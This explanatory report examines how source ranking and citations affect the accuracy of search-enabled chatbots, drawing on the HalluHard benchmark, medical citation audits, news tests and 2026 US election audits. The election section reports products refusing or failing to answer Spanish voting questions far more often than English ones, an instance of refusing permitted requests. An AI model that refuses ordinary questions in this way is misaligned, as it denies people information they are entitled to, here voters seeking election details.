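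Trusting lone sources would be no safer. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial internets and placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, even though several independent articles contained the truth and the model could search and visit pages for up to 100 rounds. The models rarely searched further when they found conflicting evidence, and they remained confident in their wrong answers.

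A minority source deserves more weight if it is closer to the event, is more recent or gives evidence a reader can check. If none of these explains the disagreement, the system should present both accounts with their sources. For Singapore, it could also look up the law itself, which would carry more weight than any number of travel pages.

### Whose ranking of sources

Critics can object that any ranking of sources builds in the biases of the people who made it. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that process images and text treat news outlets, used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. It describes those ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A ranking based on them could place a good local non-English newspaper lower only because nobody had rated it.

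Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that special interests can capture institutions and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible about their own situation than official sources. If a council denied that its water was unsafe, a system that always ranked government sources first would place the denial above residents' accurate reports.

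Different ratings of news sites broadly agree, which Ashkinaze and colleagues take as evidence that the sites really do differ in reliability. This is a reasonable argument against the claim that ratings are arbitrary, but a weaker one against the charge of shared bias, because raters who use the same language and professional standards are not fully independent.

A system without an explicit ranking of sources still favours some over others. Experiments have found preferences for repeated tables, popular websites and top search results. These preferences are harder to notice and correct than a published ranking, and anyone who can copy a page many times can exploit them.

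The objection does count against ranking sources in the same order for every question. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, even though he was an individual and *Pravda* was an institution. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that a website about medicines is a better source on drugs than on films, but that ratings by topic are not available on a large scale.

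Developers can reduce the harm by using ratings to weight sources rather than exclude them, treating an unrated source as unknown rather than bad, and showing users why one source outranked another. In the water dispute, the residents' reports would still reach the model and the reader, even if the council's page ranked first.

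## How far provenance reduces errors in practice

A chatbot that searches the web and cites what it finds can still mislead a user. Its answer may be false, the cited page may not support it, and the user may not notice either error. For example, the chatbot may correctly say that Tomas Reil is the mayor of Eastmere but link to a page about the harbour at the other Eastmere. It may also wrongly say that Ada Brandt is the mayor and cite a 2019 article that supports the claim word for word. Most audits measure only one of these three problems, so their percentages are rarely comparable.

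Search both gives the model text it would not otherwise have and gives the software a list of pages to show the user. Auditors of a finished product usually can't tell which of the two made a difference.

### Checking claims against the full text of their sources

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark that tested models with and without web search on questions that need long, detailed answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The tested model is prompted to cite a source for every factual claim.

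To limit the cost, the researchers scored 500 of the 950 conversations, 100 in each of the first three subjects and all 200 on programming. They sampled up to five claims from each answer outside programming and checked each claim with software that works in three steps:

1. It searches the web for the cited source and other evidence, in up to five rounds.
2. It downloads promising pages and PDFs in full and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
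3. A language model decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the software checks each one as a whole. It marks an answer as hallucinated if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

The table shows hallucination rates for the two models the researchers tested both ways. These were leading models at the start of 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them.

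| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking: no search | GPT-5.2 thinking: search | Claude Opus 4.5: no search | Claude Opus 4.5: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average error rate, but almost all of the improvement came on questions about research papers and medical guidelines. Its programming answers got slightly worse. GPT-5.2 also improved most on those two subjects, but its error rate on legal cases rose slightly. That rise probably means little, because changing only how long the model reasoned also moved the legal rate up and down by several points.

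The 60 percent figure for Claude counts a claim as a failure if the fact or its reference is wrong, or if the source supports the claim only partially, so it is not the share of statements that were false. Without search, a model has to recall both the fact and an exact reference for it. Under the especially strict instructions for legal cases, a citation with the wrong year or page number fails even if the case exists and the court decided what the model claims.

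The rate can also leave out false answers. Fan and colleagues treat outdated information as a separate problem from hallucination, so if a model named Ada Brandt as mayor and cited the 2019 article, its answer might not be counted as a hallucination.

Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the questions. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models have a rate of about 1 percent without search on LongFact, a test that mostly covers well-documented subjects. On HalluHard, GPT-5 without search had a rate of 71.8 percent.

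### Errors that remain with search

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported separately how often the reference was wrong and how often the source did not support the claim, though the same claim can have both errors.

| Model | Wrong or nonexistent reference | Claim not supported by its source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
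| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed about four fifths of the reference errors in both Claude and GPT-5.2. It removed 65 percent of Claude's unsupported claims but only 30 percent of GPT-5.2's. Nearly every remaining hallucination involved a claim that its source did not support. These errors are harder to notice because the link works and the page is about the right subject.

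In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the correct paper. But according to that paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only the title and authors would have missed the error.

One cause is that the models often could not open the papers they cited, because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs and the models could not open PDFs from the links in their search results. They may therefore have filled in details after seeing only an abstract or a search result. Fan and colleagues also suggest that papers' detailed contents appear less often in training data than their titles do.

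Claude also cited more encyclopedic pages than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia articles are easier to open and summarise correctly, which probably explains part of Claude's lower error rate. A model may therefore score worse for citing the original paper, even when the paper is the better source.

Errors can also persist through a conversation. Between 4 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in models' first answers to research questions appeared again in later answers. Models take the whole conversation as input each time, so an incorrect reference in one answer becomes part of the input for the next. Hallucination rates rose over three turns of conversation in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming, where the questions usually became narrower.

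### How reliable the judge is

To test the checking software, two postgraduate students read the sources and labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often the students agreed with each other and how often three automatic methods agreed with the labels the students settled on.

| Comparison | Does the reference exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
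|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's software | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an older method | 94.0% | 81.8% |

SAFE reads only the short extracts shown in search results, which may explain why it did worst at judging support. HalluHard's software was the best of the three, but it still disagreed with the students on about one claim in eight. If most of those mistakes went in the same direction, a reported rate of 30 percent could be wrong by several points. An error of that size is too small to explain a halving of the rate, but it makes small differences between models less certain.

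The students' check covered research papers. Court judgments and medical guidelines might be easier or harder to assess, so the result supports the legal and medical figures less directly.

### Questions with one right answer

Search has a clearer effect on accuracy when a question has a short, undisputed answer. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1 percent of SimpleQA right. GPT-5 got about half of the same questions right in Kalai and colleagues' experiment on rewarding abstention. The setups differed, so search may not account for the whole difference. About 3 percent of SimpleQA's official answers are probably wrong, which leaves models with search little room to improve.

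The *HalluHard* and SimpleQA results are compatible because the two benchmarks grade answers differently. A SimpleQA answer is right if it gives the correct name or date, whichever page it came from, while a HalluHard claim has to match its own citation in every detail.

A medical test also measured only whether answers were correct. *Cardiology Knowledge Assessment of Retrieval-Augmented Open versus Proprietary Large Language Models* (2026) gave 14 models 449 multiple-choice questions in the style of a specialist exam, with and without a collection of 123 guidelines and textbook documents. Nearly all the models did better with the documents, and smaller, weaker ones gained most. The stronger models may have gained less because they already had facts from the documents in their weights.

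That test also used documents that doctors would trust. An open web search has to find the right page among many wrong or outdated ones, so its benefit could be smaller.

### Legal questions

Of these tests, the legal part of *HalluHard* most closely resembles legal research. Of its 250 questions, 200 come from a 2025 assessment of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. A language model wrote the other 50 in the style of past California bar exams, and a law student reviewed them. One question is whether a witness may testify that a defendant announced, the night before an alleged assault, a plan to visit a distant city.

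For such a question, HalluHard grades whether each cited case or rule exists and contains what the model attributes to it. It does not grade the answer itself, although the question has a right answer under the rules of evidence. A model could therefore score perfectly despite drawing the wrong conclusion from correctly cited rules, or lose points for a wrong page number even though its advice is sound.

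Search reduced Claude's rate on these questions by about a quarter but did not reduce GPT-5.2's. Reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. Without search, its rate was 46.4 percent with reasoning off and 25.7 to 33.5 percent with reasoning on. One possible explanation is that famous cases appear often enough in training data for a model to recall them, but Fan and colleagues did not test this. They tested general-purpose models, so the figures do not apply to products that search a professional legal database.

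### Medical references

Early tests of medical answers from models with search found that many cited sources were real but did not support the text. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, describes an answer from GPT-4 with retrieval that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, in which current runs one way. The cited source discussed only biphasic devices, in which current runs both ways, so it could not confirm the dose, whether or not the dose was right. In another answer, the model wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the cited source concluded the opposite.

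Newer tools seem to have nearly eliminated invented references, at least when they search a medical collection. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave a retrieval tool for doctors 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 references it returned. They could not confirm that any were invented, and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They did not test whether the references supported the tool's medical claims.

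General chatbots did worse in a test by Shin, Lee and colleagues, posted as a preprint and summarised in Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026). The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 review articles on cardiology with web search on, and compared all 8,050 references with PubMed, the main database of medical papers. They found problems in 11.5 percent of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2 percent of Claude's and 29.6 percent of Gemini's. With about 30 references in an average article, even the lowest rate would mean three or four faulty ones.

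Only 0.6 percent of the faulty references were entirely made up. In 77 percent, the PubMed identifier was valid but belonged to a different article.

This category covers only identifiers that lead to the wrong article. Yesil Science describes the errors more broadly, as real papers cited for claims they do not contain, but the model may have used a suitable paper and attached the wrong number to it. A reference with a correct identifier might also fail to support its sentence, and a comparison with PubMed records alone would not reveal this.

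The data don't settle whether popular topics are as prone to errors as obscure ones. The summary also concludes that they are, because the difference between topics was not statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Every model in this test had search on, so the test does not measure how much search helped. Models that write references from memory, as in the audits described earlier, often cite works that do not exist. *HalluHard* found a large drop in reference errors when search was on, so search is probably responsible for much of the difference between those audits and this test.

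### News answers

The largest test of news answers compared AI assistants with each other rather than with versions that had no search. The European Broadcasting Union published the results, from 22 public broadcasters, in an October press release (EBU, 2025). According to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*, journalists in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from assistants including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini.

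AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing and accuracy were rated separately. Serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, affected 31 percent of answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20 percent.

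At least 11 percent of the answers must therefore have had a serious sourcing problem but no major accuracy problem. Some were presumably correct statements credited to the wrong outlet. Checking only whether those statements were true would not have caught the misattribution, but a broadcaster has good reason to object when an assistant attributes to it something it never published.

Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, more than twice the rate of the other assistants. The EBU attributes this largely to poor sourcing, so the figure may be a weak measure of how often Gemini was factually wrong. It also applies to Gemini as it was in 2025.

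In their report, the EBU and BBC note improvements since an earlier BBC study but warn that the results from many broadcasters are not directly comparable with that study. The improvement could come from better search, models or citation.

In a smaller test in August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four ordinary search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

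In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots mostly rejected the false claims. They did better than lists of search results, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than those lists. A list of links shows where each claim comes from, often more plainly than a chatbot does, but it leaves the reader to judge the sources. In this test, that protected readers less than an answer that openly contradicted the false premise.

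### Voting information in 2026

The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave researchers a good reason to test chatbots on facts that vary by election and place. Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, tested four chatbots, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported the results. The research organisation ISD published *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) in September. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) summarises an interim report by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026) reports a test they ran for the *Washington Post*, and CyberScoop reported on one by the nonprofit States United.

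| Source | Date | What the researchers tested | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government | May | Four chatbots, over 3,100 questions on all topics | Election answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD | September | General questions in English | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated answers | 29% |
| Gardner | October | Seven products, questions on how to vote | Answers with an outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
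| Schaul and Duncan | October | Six chatbots, over 3,000 voter guides | Wrong district, among guides that named one | 22% |
| CyberScoop | 2026 | Two models, three states | Errors in follow-up tests | 0% |

The figures measure different things, so they do not show that chatbots improved between May and October or that one group was stricter than another. ISD's 29 percent, for example, includes 16 percent of answers that were only incomplete or unclear, about 6 percent that were outdated and another 6 percent that were inaccurate. Few other audits separate outdated answers from other errors.

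An answer with no errors can also be unhelpful. The models in the States United test made no errors in the 2026 follow-ups in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Yet ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of primary candidates for governor 88.9 percent of the time, and the answers linked to a state election website less than 40 percent of the time. The study treats that link as the most important measure of usefulness to voters. These answers were accurate but often lacked the link, which is the reverse of a false answer with good citations.

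### The test of seven products

Innovating for the Public Good tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, with 1,571,181 citations. The questions were popular Google searches in their original wording.

That is about ten citations per answer, so a lack of links was not the main problem. In the October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9 percent could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, 5.1 percent of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9 percent had a clear error or a misleading claim. Gardner's summary does not give the size of the October sample, so the uncertainty around these percentages is unknown.

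Accuracy on voting questions depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story.

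Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had separately compared the interface with the web version and found similar responses, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot judge how far it answers the objection. The *Washington Post* also found Claude among the two chatbots most often wrong, in a test that asked for something different.

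Claude might have made some of its errors because it didn't search the web. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two of the company's models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of questions about the midterms. If Claude searched as often in the nonprofit's test, most of its errors must have occurred when it did search. But developers can configure search, so the rate in Anthropic's test may not apply to the nonprofit's.

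The wording of a question also changed which sources the products cited. On questions that repeated attacks on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent of citations, while local news rose to 31 percent and partisan outlets rose to 8.3 percent. A user who asks a hostile question may therefore get an answer based on different sources without noticing.

The products also gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. When Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15 percent of those citations led to a page in Spanish. A page in English may be of little use to someone who asked in Spanish, even if it supports the answer.

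### Voter guides and the pages behind their errors

Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to write voter guides for an address in every US county. About 41 percent of the guides named the right congressional district, about 11 percent named a wrong one and 48 percent named none. Of the guides that named a district, 22 percent got it wrong. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually gave no district.

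The guides contained examples of all three failures. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate election that was not taking place, which looks like a hallucination. Google's AI Mode gave an outdated answer, showing Representative Steny Hoyer facing a challenger although he had announced in January that he would retire. Claude conflated sources when it named Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as Wyoming's candidates for the US Senate. Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.

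Citations let the *Post*'s reporters trace some errors to their sources. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district and cited a small website that had the same mistake and labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner corrected the mistake after the *Post* got in touch.

In this case the citation worked as provenance should, leading from a false answer to the page that contained the error and to someone who could fix it. But the correction came from reporters who already suspected a mistake, and after ChatGPT had given the answer. A voter in Burke County who opened the link would have found the same error on the cited page.

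### Separating retrieval from provenance

None of these audits isolates the effect of provenance on whether answers are true. *HalluHard* comes closest to isolating the effect of retrieval, because its models had to cite sources both with and without search. But it did not test models that searched without having to cite anything, so it cannot show whether requiring citations makes answers more accurate, has no effect, or leads models to add details that their sources do not contain.

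According to Fan and colleagues, hallucination is most common in answers to questions about obscure facts and in detailed, cited claims. But detailed claims offer more opportunities for error with or without citations, so this does not show that citing causes the errors.

The cardiology exam measures how reference documents affect multiple-choice answers, but not whether recording which document supported which answer adds any benefit. The news and election audits compared products that differed in search, citations, models and safety instructions all at once.

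Some of the laboratory experiments described earlier kept the documents the same and changed only the information about them. Labelling text as coming from the model's memory or from search made little difference in Astute RAG, while explicit expiry dates helped large models a great deal. Provenance can therefore affect whether an answer is true, but apparently only if it includes information the model needs for that question.

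Citations added to a finished answer, as in the Granite test, may help software or a reader find errors in it, but they cannot correct those errors.

Software can already do some of this checking. In the cardiology study that Yesil Science describes, Shin and colleagues tested a method in which a language model verifies references step by step. On 270 references that experts had judged, the method found 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208. The test covered only references in one medical field, so it does not show that software can judge medical claims equally well.

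### Whether readers check the sources

A citation can help a reader catch an error only if the reader opens it and compares it with the answer. In a survey described by Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The share who verify a particular claim is probably lower, because the figure is self-reported and some users may click only to read more.

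Citations may also affect readers who never open them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports another survey, which links people's trust in AI answers to the news brands that the answers mention. If the brand names cause that trust, a false answer might gain credibility from the name of a respected newspaper that never published the claim. The survey makes this effect plausible, but it would take an experiment to confirm it.

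Careful checking also takes time. The two students who tested HalluHard's judge needed around ten hours for a little over 120 claims, or about five minutes per claim, because they had to understand each research paper first. A page with a voting deadline is much quicker to check, but even at one minute each, the ten citations in an average answer from the election test would take ten minutes.

Many chatbots add a warning that their answers may be wrong. In the *Washington Post* test, the warning often appeared beneath a long, partly incorrect voter guide. Jevin West, a researcher at the University of Washington, told the newspaper that such warnings have limited effect. ChatGPT and Claude also placed a separate link to a trusted election site under many answers, which West considered a step in the right direction. The *Post* did not measure how many voters used the warnings or the links.

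A correct answer from a model does not guarantee that the reader will be correctly informed. Naked Capitalism's *Half of AI Health Answers Are Wrong Even Though They Sound Convincing* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots on their own could get the right medical answer almost 95 percent of the time. People who used the same chatbots got it less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who did not use them. The study was not about citations, but it shows that a model's own score can be a poor predictor of what its users will conclude.

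None of the audits described here tested whether citations help people notice false answers or make them more likely to believe them. An experiment could test this by showing randomly chosen groups of readers the same false answer with no source, with a link, or with the exact passage and its date. It would measure how many people in each group believed the answer, opened the source and found the error. It would also need to include true answers, because otherwise a display that made readers distrust everything would seem to work perfectly.
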